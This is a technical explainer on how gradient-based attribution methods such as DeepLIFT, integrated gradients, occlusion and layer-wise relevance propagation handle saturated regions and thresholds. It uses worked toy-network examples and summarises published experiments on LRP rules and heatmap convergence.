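# Saturation and misleading credit in DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and related attribution methods

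## What it means for an attribution method to fail in a flat region

An attribution method is a technique for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes a trained network and one input (an image, a sentence, a stretch of DNA) and gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. For images, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the numbers as a heatmap. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists other names for the same thing, including sensitivity map, feature relevance and feature contribution. Well-known methods include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

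Many attribution methods rely on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input. A feature can push the output up to a ceiling, where the network is flat and small changes to the feature no longer matter. This is called saturation. The gradient is then zero, so the feature receives no credit for an output it helped produce. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both fix this problem, but the credit they assign depends on which input the user chooses for comparison.

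### Attribution, gradients and references

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, gives a definition of attribution that fits all of these methods. Let F(x) be the network's output for the input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let x′ be a second input, chosen for comparison and called the *reference*, or baseline. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x), relative to x′. For object recognition, the reference is often a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by pointing to how people assign blame. When people blame a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it.

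A network consists of units. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights, adds a constant b, the *bias term*, and passes the sum z = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b through a nonlinear function. The simplest common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU has slope 1 when its input z is positive and 0 when z is negative. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, which means that its input space is divided into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

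The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a purely linear model F(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b it equals the weight wᵢ, and practitioners who want to understand a linear model's prediction regularly look at the products wᵢxᵢ. *Gradient × input* carries this habit over to neural networks:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016), the first paper on DeepLIFT, describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero.

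*Completeness* is the requirement that the attributions account for the whole difference between the prediction and the output at the reference:

Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

The DeepLIFT papers call this requirement summation-to-delta. Sundararajan and colleagues treat it as a sanity check, which is important when someone uses the network's score as a quantity, such as an insurer computing premiums from credit data. Gradient × input passes the check in a linear model with a reference of zero, where the products wᵢxᵢ add up to F(x) − F(0) because the bias term cancels, but it fails in a flat region.

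### One input

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Below x = 1 the ReLU is active and f(x) = 1 − (1 − x) = x. Above x = 1 its input, 1 − x, is negative, so the ReLU returns 0 and the output stays at 1 however large x becomes. Between the reference x′ = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole rise, and completeness requires its credit to be exactly 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so gradient × input gives x a credit of 2 × 0 = 0.

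The bias terms account for the missing credit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that in a ReLU network without bias terms the products xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ add up exactly to F(x), because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Such a network can therefore be completely flat only where its output is zero. A plateau at 1 needs bias terms, and f has two, the 1 outside the ReLU and the 1 inside it. At x = 2 the ReLU contributes nothing, so the output is the outer constant. Srinivas and Fleuret propose a method that credits bias terms as well as inputs, and at x = 2 it gives 1 to the outer bias and 0 to the inner one. This leaves out the role of x, since the output equals the outer constant only because x is large enough to switch the ReLU off.

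Smooth units behave almost the same way. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At z = 5, its value is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.007. Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that the gates in recurrent networks, which control what the network's memory keeps, commonly use sigmoid or tanh units, and that very high or very low inputs to these units can be highly significant even though the gradient is almost zero.

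A ReLU can also affect the output by becoming inactive. Shrikumar and colleagues opened their 2016 paper with an example of a network whose two inputs have reference values of 0. When both inputs are −1, a ReLU inside the network falls from 2 to 0 and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the gradients for both inputs are zero. In this flat region, the gradients miss the features that lowered the output, whereas in f they miss the feature that raised it.

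Saturation occurs in trained networks as well as toy ones. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), an earlier paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, scaled the pixel intensities of real images from zero to full strength and found that Inception, a large image classifier, saturated even though it predicted well. The paper suggests, only as a hypothesis, that the gradients of important features are substantial early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features adequately and the input lies far from the decision boundary. If that is right, saturation affects the features on which the network relies most, which would make it a more serious fault than zeros scattered at random.

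### Two inputs, either of which is enough

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the main DeepLIFT paper, illustrate saturation with a slightly larger network:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), y = 1 − h

For nonnegative inputs, y equals i₁ + i₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. When both inputs are 0, h = 1 and y = 0. When both are 1, the ReLU's input is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so h = 0 and y = 1.

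The chain rule gives the gradient at (1, 1) for each input as the derivative of y with respect to h times the derivative of h with respect to that input. The first derivative is −1. The second is 0 for both inputs, because the ReLU is inactive whenever i₁ + i₂ exceeds 1, so both gradients are 0. (A later passage of the paper mistakenly gives the derivative of y with respect to h as 0, which contradicts its earlier description of the network.) Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by an input of 1, so both attributions are also 0.

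A natural response is to give up on infinitesimal changes and remove each feature outright. This is *occlusion*, a technique that goes back to experiments in which a grey patch covered one part of an image at a time. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write its simplest version as

aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to 0)

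Occlusion works in the one-input network, where f(2) − f(0) = 1 gives the input full credit. It fails in the two-input network. Setting i₁ to 0 and leaving i₂ at 1 gives h = ReLU(0) = 0 and y = 1, the same output as before. By symmetry, removing only i₂ doesn't change the output either. Only removing both inputs drops the output to 0.

Ancona and colleagues also show that the credit occlusion gives a feature equals the feature's value multiplied by the average derivative as that feature alone moves from 0 to its actual value. In the one-input network, x moves from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 over half of that range and 0 over the rest, so the average is ½ and the credit is ½ times 2, or 1. In the two-input network, i₁ moves from 0 to 1 while i₂ stays at 1. The sum of the inputs never falls below 1, so the derivative is 0 throughout and i₁ gets no credit. Occlusion therefore leaves the flat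 region when only one feature is keeping the network in it, but not when two features are each sufficient, because the remaining feature keeps the network there.

| Method | Credit to x in f, at x = 2 | Credits to i₁ and i₂ in y, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Total required by completeness, with a reference of zero | 1 | 1 |

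The same situation arises with image patches. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test with two patches that contribute equally to the output, either of which is enough for the exact prediction. Ideally, an attribution method should credit both. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, and the paper predicts that it will credit only one patch, since one is enough to do that.

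### Saturation sensitivity

Srinivas and Fleuret define saturation, broadly, as "zero input attribution to regions of zero function gradient". Their example is f at x = 2. A method has *saturation sensitivity* if it still gives credit in a flat region to whatever produced the output. They add that this property is close in spirit to completeness, since a method must use more than the output's response to small changes to satisfy it. Their definition makes saturation a fault of the attribution, whereas *Gradients of Counterfactuals* used the word for the flattening of the function itself near the input. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a good method can still assign credit where the network is flat.

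Srinivas and Fleuret coined the label "saturation sensitivity", although their text gives the impression that they borrowed it. They write that Shrikumar and colleagues had exposed counter-intuitive behaviour in gradient methods by appealing to a property "called saturation sensitivity". Shrikumar and colleagues did make this argument, using the inactive ReLU in 2016 and the two-input network in 2017, but the phrase does not appear in the main text of either paper. The term in the 2017 paper is "the saturation problem". In slides from the same year as the full-gradient paper, Srinivas (2019) restated the property as freedom from "non-attribution due to saturation", which is perhaps a clearer name.

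Sundararajan and colleagues had meanwhile turned the one-input case into a formal axiom, Sensitivity(a). A method satisfies it if, whenever an input and a reference differ in one feature and have different predictions, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. Gradients violate this axiom. In f, the inputs 0 and 2 differ in the only feature and the predictions are 0 and 1, but the attribution is 0.

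Sensitivity(a) is a much narrower requirement than saturation sensitivity, because it applies only when the input and the reference differ in one feature and produce different outputs. In the two-input network, the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0) differ in two features. Using (0, 1) or (1, 0) as the reference reduces the difference to one feature, but the output is 1 at both of those points and at (1, 1), so the axiom still does not apply. Occlusion satisfies the axiom but fails in this network. When the input and the reference differ in one feature, replacing that feature with its reference value turns the input into the reference, so occlusion assigns the feature the entire difference in output. Occlusion therefore always satisfies Sensitivity(a), yet it gives zero to both inputs at (1, 1), the example that made saturation a central concern of the DeepLIFT papers. *Robust Explainability*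 (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, also lists the handling of saturation and the one-feature sensitivity condition as separate requirements.

Completeness implies Sensitivity(a), as Sundararajan and colleagues note, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive all the credit for the change in output. Completeness also applies to the two-input network, where Sensitivity(a) does not, and requires the credits to add up to 1, so they cannot both be zero. But it does not determine how the credit is divided. Credits of ½ and ½ would satisfy it, as would 1 and 0 or 5 and −4.

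A method can also pass a saturation test simply by spreading credit over every feature. Such a method will credit both patches in the experiment of *Do Explanations Explain?*, and the paper warns that several methods may be doing this. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gives credit to both patches but also to a feature with no influence on the output. A second axiom from Sundararajan and colleagues, Sensitivity(b), rules this out by requiring zero credit for any variable the function does not depend on. Credit in a flat region is evidence of a good method only if the method also gives no credit to irrelevant features.

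### Two senses of "local"

*Local attribution* judges importance by how the output responds to very small changes around the given input. *Global attribution* judges a feature by its share in the whole output, or in the difference from the output at a reference. Ancona and colleagues explain the contrast with a linear model of two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose combined value after ten years is

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

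The local attributions are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into x₂. Suppose the investor has already put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The final capital is $115,000, of which x₁ supplied $105,000 and x₂ supplied $10,000 (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000). These are the global attributions, and they rank the investments in the opposite order, though both rankings are correct.

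The gradient on its own is a local attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues criticised it for this in 2017, arguing that pure gradients "only describe the local behaviour of the output" and ignore how the output behaves over a range of inputs. Integrated gradients is a global method because it averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input, so the slope leading up to a plateau counts as well as the flat stretch at the end. DeepLIFT is also global, since it distributes the difference between the output and its value at the reference.

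Gradient × input is harder to classify as local or global. Ancona and colleagues class it as global because multiplying by the input turns a rate of change into an amount. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same distinction and recommends comparing local and global explanations separately. But although gradient × input is meant to measure a global quantity, it uses only the derivative at the input itself. Where that derivative is zero, the attribution is also zero, as in both networks above.

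LRP similarly tries to account for the network's whole output score, redistributing it backwards until it reaches the input features. But Shrikumar and colleagues in 2016, and later Ancona and colleagues, proved that in ReLU networks LRP's basic rule gives the same numbers as gradient × input, apart from a small term that prevents division by zero. It therefore gives x no credit at x = 2. For the basic rule in ReLU networks, these proofs contradict the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP, like DeepLIFT, avoids the failure by taking large discrete steps across flat regions.

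The word "local" has a second use in this literature, which causes confusion, especially about DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT and LRP both use *propagation rules* that apply locally: each unit's credit passes back to the units that feed it, according to a formula that involves only those units, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input. Rules that are local in this sense can produce either a local attribution, which measures a response to small changes, or a global one, which measures a share in the output. Ordinary backpropagation of the gradient also runs unit by unit, and its result is a local attribution. DeepLIFT replaces the slope at each nonlinear unit with the ratio of two finite changes from the reference, which can be non-zero where the slope is zero, and the result is a global attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues designed these rules to pass the test that local attribution fails.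 Integrated gradients needs no rules of its own for individual units, only the ordinary gradient at several points along the line.

"Local" also has a third meaning, independent of these two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, call a method local if it explains one prediction rather than the whole model, and *Robust Explainability* makes the same distinction between local and global methods. Every method discussed here is local in that sense, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

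### When zero is the right answer

The gradient at (1, 1) is zero, and for some purposes zero is the number to report, so the two toy networks don't prove that the gradient is wrong. Ancona and colleagues describe local attribution as explaining how to change the input to obtain a desired change in the output. One practical use is constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a network err. A small adjustment to i₁ or i₂ will not move y away from 1, and the zero gradient correctly reflects this. The zeros from occlusion are also correct. Removing either input alone would leave the output unchanged, which may be exactly what an engineer needs to know. A credit of ½ for each input would be useless for that purpose, and could mislead a reader into expecting the output to drop by half.

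Srinivas and Fleuret regard both notions of importance as intuitive and prove that no list of scores for the input features can in general satisfy both. They therefore say in their poster that one can always find counter-intuitive behaviour by looking for the notion that a method violates. Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers.

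That seems right, but it does not justify a blank heatmap. People mostly use attributions to learn which features were responsible for a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know which part of an image led a network to its diagnosis, and Ancona and colleagues say that people usually want an explanation to show the effect of a feature's presence. If someone wants to know which inputs were responsible for the two-input network's output, two zeros are a false answer.

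When all the gradients are zero, they also can't be used to distinguish inputs that contributed to the output from inputs that had no effect on it. Suppose the two-input network had a third input, i₃, with no connection to the output. Its gradient would be zero, the same as the gradients of i₁ and i₂, even though i₁ and i₂ raised y from 0 to 1. A complete method that also satisfied Sensitivity(b) would give i₃ zero attribution and divide the change of 1 in y between i₁ and i₂.

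Even for someone who only wants to change the output, a zero gradient is reliable only for small changes to the input. In the one-input network, the gradient is 0 at both x = 1.01 and x = 100. Lowering x by 0.02 from 1.01 reduces the output to 0.99, but starting from 100, x must fall by more than 99 before the output changes.

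## Why layer-wise relevance propagation inherits the gradient's errors

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a way to split up a prediction without using derivatives. They call the share of the output that a unit or feature receives its *relevance*. However, as noted in the previous section, LRP's basic rule matches gradient × input in ReLU networks, so it too gives no credit in flat regions. LRP can also give a feature far more credit than the entire output when a ReLU has only just switched on.

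### The basic rule

Bach and colleagues define LRP by a conservation requirement that the relevance in each layer should add up to the output F(x). They also show that this requirement is not enough on its own. In a linear model, one could divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares would add up correctly, but every input would get the same sign as the prediction, including inputs whose contributions have the opposite sign. LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing relevance, and the literature contains several.

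The basic rule, also known as the z-rule or LRP-0, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each unit below contributed to its weighted sum. If unit i has the value xᵢ, its contribution to unit j is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, where zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

The bias bⱼ also takes a share, bⱼ/zⱼ, which reaches no input. A small network shows the procedure:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = 2h₁ − h₂

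At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the hidden units are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the output is y = 4. LRP starts by giving y a relevance of 4. Unit h₁ contributes 6 to y and h₂ contributes −2, so their relevances are also 6 and −2.

The weighted sum of h₁ is 3, made up of 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The relevance of h₁, which is 6, splits in the same proportions, so x₁ receives 8 and x₂ receives −2. The weighted sum of h₂ is 2, made up of 2 from x₁, 1 from x₂ and −1 from the bias. The relevance of h₂ is −2, so x₁ receives −2, x₂ receives −1 and the bias receives 1. In total, x₁ receives 6, x₂ receives −3 and the bias receives 1, which add up to 4.

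The shares become very large when zⱼ is close to zero. To prevent this, the *ε-rule* adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1 in both layers, the credits in the example shrink to about 5.70 and −2.82 because the stabiliser absorbs some of the relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε would absorb all of it.

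### Why this is gradient × input

In the same network, the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, and with respect to x₂ it is 2 · (−1) − 1 = −3. Multiplying these derivatives by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives 6 and −3, the same credits that the basic rule gives.

In general, the relevance of each unit equals its value times the derivative of F with respect to it. This is true at the output, where the relevance is F(x) and the derivative is 1. Suppose it is also true of every unit j in some layer, so that j has relevance xⱼ · ∂F/∂xⱼ. If the ReLU at j is on, then xⱼ = zⱼ, so dividing the relevance by zⱼ leaves ∂F/∂xⱼ, and unit i in the layer below receives xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂F/∂xⱼ from j. If the ReLU is off, xⱼ is 0, so j passes down neither relevance nor gradient. By the chain rule, adding over all the units j gives xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the same step repeats down to the input.

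Shrikumar and colleagues gave a version of this proof in 2016. It requires the denominators to include the biases, ε to be negligible, and every layer to use the basic rule. The starting relevance must also equal the output being explained, so if the network ends in a sigmoid, they apply gradient × input to the value just before it. The proof still holds with max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of a group of values, because both methods send all the credit back to that value.

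Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. It holds only if each piece lies on a line through the origin, as both pieces of a ReLU do. For example, min(z, 1) is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0, while the ratio of its output to its input is ½.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) repeats the derivation and points out that computing LRP through gradients avoids the fraction, so nothing needs stabilising. An explicit implementation needs a value for ε, which the paper calls "kind of arbitrary" and which has the most effect where the denominator is smallest. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) used a fairly large ε of 0.1 on a ReLU network trained on the Lorenz-63 system, a standard mathematical model of chaos. The resulting scores resembled gradient × input,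 with smoother redistribution because the large ε damped units with small weighted sums.

### Credit lost when a unit is off

In the two-input network from the previous section, y = 1 − h and h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂). At (1, 1), h is 0 and y is 1. The weighted sum at the output consists of 1 from the bias and −1 · 0 = 0 from h, so LRP assigns all the relevance to the bias in its first step and has none to pass back through h to the inputs.

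The inputs raised y by switching h off. But a ReLU that is off has an activation of 0, so any rule that divides relevance in proportion to activation gives h none. Adding a stabiliser changes only the denominator, and 0/1.1 is still 0.

Bach and colleagues describe this loss, showing that a unit passes on only Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) to the units below, which here is 1 · (1 − 1/1) = 0. Sarpong and Commey say LRP satisfies conservation by construction and therefore completeness, but this is true of the input features only when the biases absorb no relevance.

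Bach and colleagues suggest redistributing the bias's relevance among the units below if necessary. Dividing it equally works well in this network. Since h is the only unit feeding y, h receives the full relevance of 1. Its weighted sum is −1, with −1 from each input and 1 from the bias. The basic rule therefore gives 1 to each input and −1 to the bias. Dividing that −1 equally between the inputs lowers each one's relevance by ½, to ½.

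Dividing the bias equally ignores whether each input affects the output. If the network had a third input with a weight of zero, the bias's −1 would split three ways, leaving i₁ and i₂ with ⅔ each and the irrelevant input with −⅓. This violates the axiom Sensitivity(b). Sarpong and Commey note that LRP does not satisfy this axiom in general.

### Too much credit just above a threshold

Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated the opposite error in 2017 with a single ReLU:

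y = ReLU(x − 10)

At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient × input gives x a credit of 10.1, and the remaining −10 belongs to the bias. The basic LRP rule gives x the same credit because x contributed 10.1 to a weighted sum of 0.1, so it receives 101 times the output's relevance of 0.1. Completeness with a reference of zero would require a credit of 0.1, since the output is 0 when x is 0.

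Shrikumar and colleagues call this a thresholding artifact. Just below x = 10 the credit is 0, and just above it the credit is slightly more than 10, although the output has barely changed. Above x = 10, the credit always exceeds the output by 10, the size of the bias, so the error matters most when x is only slightly above 10. At x = 1,000 the credit is 1,000 for an output of 990, a difference few people would notice on a heatmap.

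The ε-rule replaces the jump with a steep slope. With ε = 0.1, the credit to x is 5.05 at x = 10.1, which is still about fifty times the output, and rises to 10 at x = 11.

The same overshoot affects scores for hidden units. In *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) consider a hidden unit that passes x unchanged to a ReLU, which outputs max(x − 1, 0). At x = 1.01 the output is 0.01, but multiplying the hidden unit's activation by its gradient gives 1.01. The unit is the only one in its layer, so its influence ought to match the output. Their measure, *conductance*, adds up the gradient along the path from a baseline and gives the unit 0.01. (The paper sets x slightly below 1, where the gradient and the score are both zero, but the example works slightly above 1.)

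Experiments by Dhamdhere and colleagues on a large image classifier give mixed evidence about how much the overshoot matters in practice. Over 100 images, they removed one filter (a group of units that detect the same pattern) at a time and measured the drop in score. Gradient × activation had a correlation of 0.92 with this drop, compared with 0.79 for conductance. They discount this result because removing filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient. They also used each measure to choose filters on which to train new classifiers. Average accuracy over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for gradient × activation with five filters, and 88% and 84% with twenty. The comparison does not isolate the overshoot, so some of the difference may have other causes.

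### Leaving out the biases

One way to stop the overshoot is to leave the bias out of the denominator. In the threshold example, x would then be the only contributor, with a share of 10.1/10.1, and would receive exactly 0.1. Published versions of the rule differ on whether to include the bias. Bach and colleagues leave it out of an introductory example but include it in their rule for neural networks. Sarpong and Commey print the rule without it.

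In the two-input network, leaving out the bias works until the ReLU switches off. If both inputs are 0.4995, then h = 0.001 and y = 0.999. All of the output's relevance goes to h and then splits equally between i₁ and i₂. But at (1, 1), the share of h becomes 0/0, which is undefined. Adding ε to the denominator makes the share 0, so both inputs again get no relevance.

Removing the bias also creates an error when the bias is responsible for the output. For y = x + 100 at x = 0.001, the rule would credit x with 100.001, though x added only 0.001.

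### Tanh and sigmoid units

LRP differs from gradient × input when a network uses activation functions other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε-rule, with negligible ε, is equivalent to multiplying the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the derivative f′(z) of each nonlinearity.

| Unit and its input z | Output f(z) | Derivative f′(z) | LRP's ratio f(z)/z |
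|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, z = 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU, z = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh, z = 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.2 |
| Sigmoid, z = 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.199 |
| Sigmoid, z = 0.01 | 0.5025 | 0.25 | 50.25 |
| Sigmoid, z = −0.01 | 0.4975 | 0.25 | −49.75 |

For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 5 the curve is almost flat, but the average includes the steep part near zero, so LRP passes back about a thousand times as much credit as the gradient does. Sundararajan and colleagues are therefore right that LRP steps across flat regions in the case of tanh units. But a ReLU is flat where its output is zero, so its ratio there is also zero.

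The credit therefore depends on the network's implementation. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the previous section equals min(x, 1) for every x. At x = 2, LRP gives x no credit in the ReLU version. If a single clipped unit computes min(x, 1) directly, the ratio is ½ and x receives 2 · ½ = 1. LRP thus violates *implementation invariance*, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

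Even with tanh, LRP can give an input too much credit if a bias caused the saturation. For tanh(x + 5) at x = 0.1, LRP assigns x a relevance of about 0.02. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by only about 0.000016, and gradient × input gives a similar figure. LRP's value is too large because it uses the average slope of tanh from z = 0 to z = 5.1, where z = x + 5, but the unit was already saturated at x = 0.

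Sigmoid units cause a different problem. Their output is ½ at z = 0, so the ratio of output to input becomes enormous near zero and changes sign there, although the derivative hardly changes. Bach and colleagues had proposed their rule for ReLU and tanh, noting that both functions are zero at zero. When Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on handwritten digits, it failed to produce meaningful attributions with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that is also above zero at z = 0) and concentrated the credit on a few features. They suggest, but do not prove, that the large ratio near zero was the cause.

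### Rules that favour positive contributions

Very large credits arise when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving a small denominator. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed treating the two separately. Their *αβ-rule*, in the notation most later papers use, is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α − β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ and zᵢⱼ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are their totals, including the bias. (In the original paper, the rule has a plus sign and α + β = 1.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the *z⁺-rule*, which leaves out negative contributions. The remaining contributions can't cancel, so every share lies between 0 and 1.

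The *γ-rule* is a compromise that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative weights unchanged. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) shows that raising γ reduces the magnitude of every share and brings the rule steadily closer to the z⁺-rule. This explains why raising γ makes heatmaps more stable.

These rules largely correct the overshoot, but they do not restore credit that an inactive ReLU has blocked:

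| Rule | Credit to x in ReLU(x − 10), at x = 10.1 | Credits to i₁ and i₂, at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, same as gradient × input | 10.1 | 0 and 0 |
| ε-rule, ε = 0.1 | 5.05 | 0 and 0 |
| Basic rule without biases | 0.1 | undefined |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 0.198 | 0 and 0 |
| z⁺-rule | 0.1 | 0 and 0 |
| Total required by completeness, with a reference of zero | 0.1 | 1 |

The z⁺-rule also discards evidence against the prediction. In the network with y = 2h₁ − h₂, it passes all 4 units of relevance to h₁ and from there to x₁. The other input, x₂, gets 0, even though setting it to zero would raise the output from 4 to 7.

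### Insensitivity to later layers

Ignoring negative contributions has a more serious consequence in deep networks. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) showed that heatmaps from positive-only rules hardly depend on the network's later layers, which determine the predicted class.

Under the z⁺-rule, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. In a network with two units per layer, for example, each unit might send 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split is 60/40 after one layer, 52/48 after two and 50.4/49.6 after three. If it all starts at the second unit, the splits are reversed. After five layers, both splits are almost exactly 50/50, so the result barely depends on where the relevance started.

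Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of *rank 1*, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap or reverse its sign. Researchers normally rescale heatmaps before displaying them, which removes the change in scale. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If each unit in the example sent 150% to the unit below and −50% to the other, the difference between the two starting points would double at every layer.

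"When Explanations Lie: Why Many Modified BP Attributions Fail" tested the methods on a six-layer network trained on small images and on two much deeper image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 validation images. One test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using SSIM, a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Methods that converged scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one image, the z⁺-rule's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

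In a second test, Sixt and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The heatmaps from the converging methods stayed almost the same even after the randomization reached the convolutional layers. In a third test, they inserted random relevance vectors near the output, passed them back and measured how closely the vectors aligned. Nearly all the modified backpropagation methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The common setting α = 2, β = 1 converged as well, despite its negative entries. Much larger values of α and β could avoid convergence, but they made the heatmaps noisy.

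Only the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT showed no such convergence. The basic rule did not converge because it equals gradient × input. LRP users must therefore choose between rules that avoid the gradient's overshoot but tend to lose information about the class, and the basic rule, which keeps this information but has all of the gradient's errors.

DeepLIFT avoided convergence for a different reason. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights let each affect the other as they pass back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

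Sixt and colleagues also tested a common compromise that uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and an αβ-rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the heatmaps, but mostly by making them stronger or weaker in different places, without showing different details. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because standard image datasets usually show one object per image, so a heatmap that ignores the class can still look right. They accept that the problem may be harmless in some applications, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features may be enough.

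### The case for LRP's rules

LRP's developers have argued for it on both conceptual and experimental grounds. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) contrasts it with sensitivity analysis, which scores a pixel only by the size of its weight or gradient. The paper argues that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier reacts to it. This is a good argument against using the gradient alone, but gradient × input meets the same condition. Requiring a feature to be present also makes LRP ignore a ReLU that influenced the output by switching off.

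Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, answered the criticism based on random weights. Using three image classifiers and 1,000 images, they blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, even though those methods had done better in the randomization test.

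Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the discrepancy. First, random noise does extremely well in the randomization test because two unrelated noise patterns have low similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage in the test. Second, randomizing the upper layers changes the network less than one might expect. Strong activations from the lower layers are likely to remain influential, and in ResNets, skip connections carry signals around the randomized layers. A faithful heatmap should therefore stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to randomization at all, but cannot rank the methods that do.

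This is a convincing objection to ranking methods by their SSIM scores after randomization, but a less convincing defence of the z⁺-rule, because the comparison between the cat and the spaniel used a trained network with its weights intact. Two nearly identical heatmaps are no use for explaining why the network chose one class over the other. The blurring test may not reveal this weakness either, since a method can do well on an image with one object just by finding the object. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring also produces partly implausible images and that the results depend on how one alters the images.

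### Choosing a rule

LRP users often assign different rules to different layers. Sarpong and Commey report that such combinations have been more faithful to models in experiments than any single rule. But according to *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), the main issue with the modified methods is that users must adjust ε, γ, α and β, or mix rules, for each dataset.

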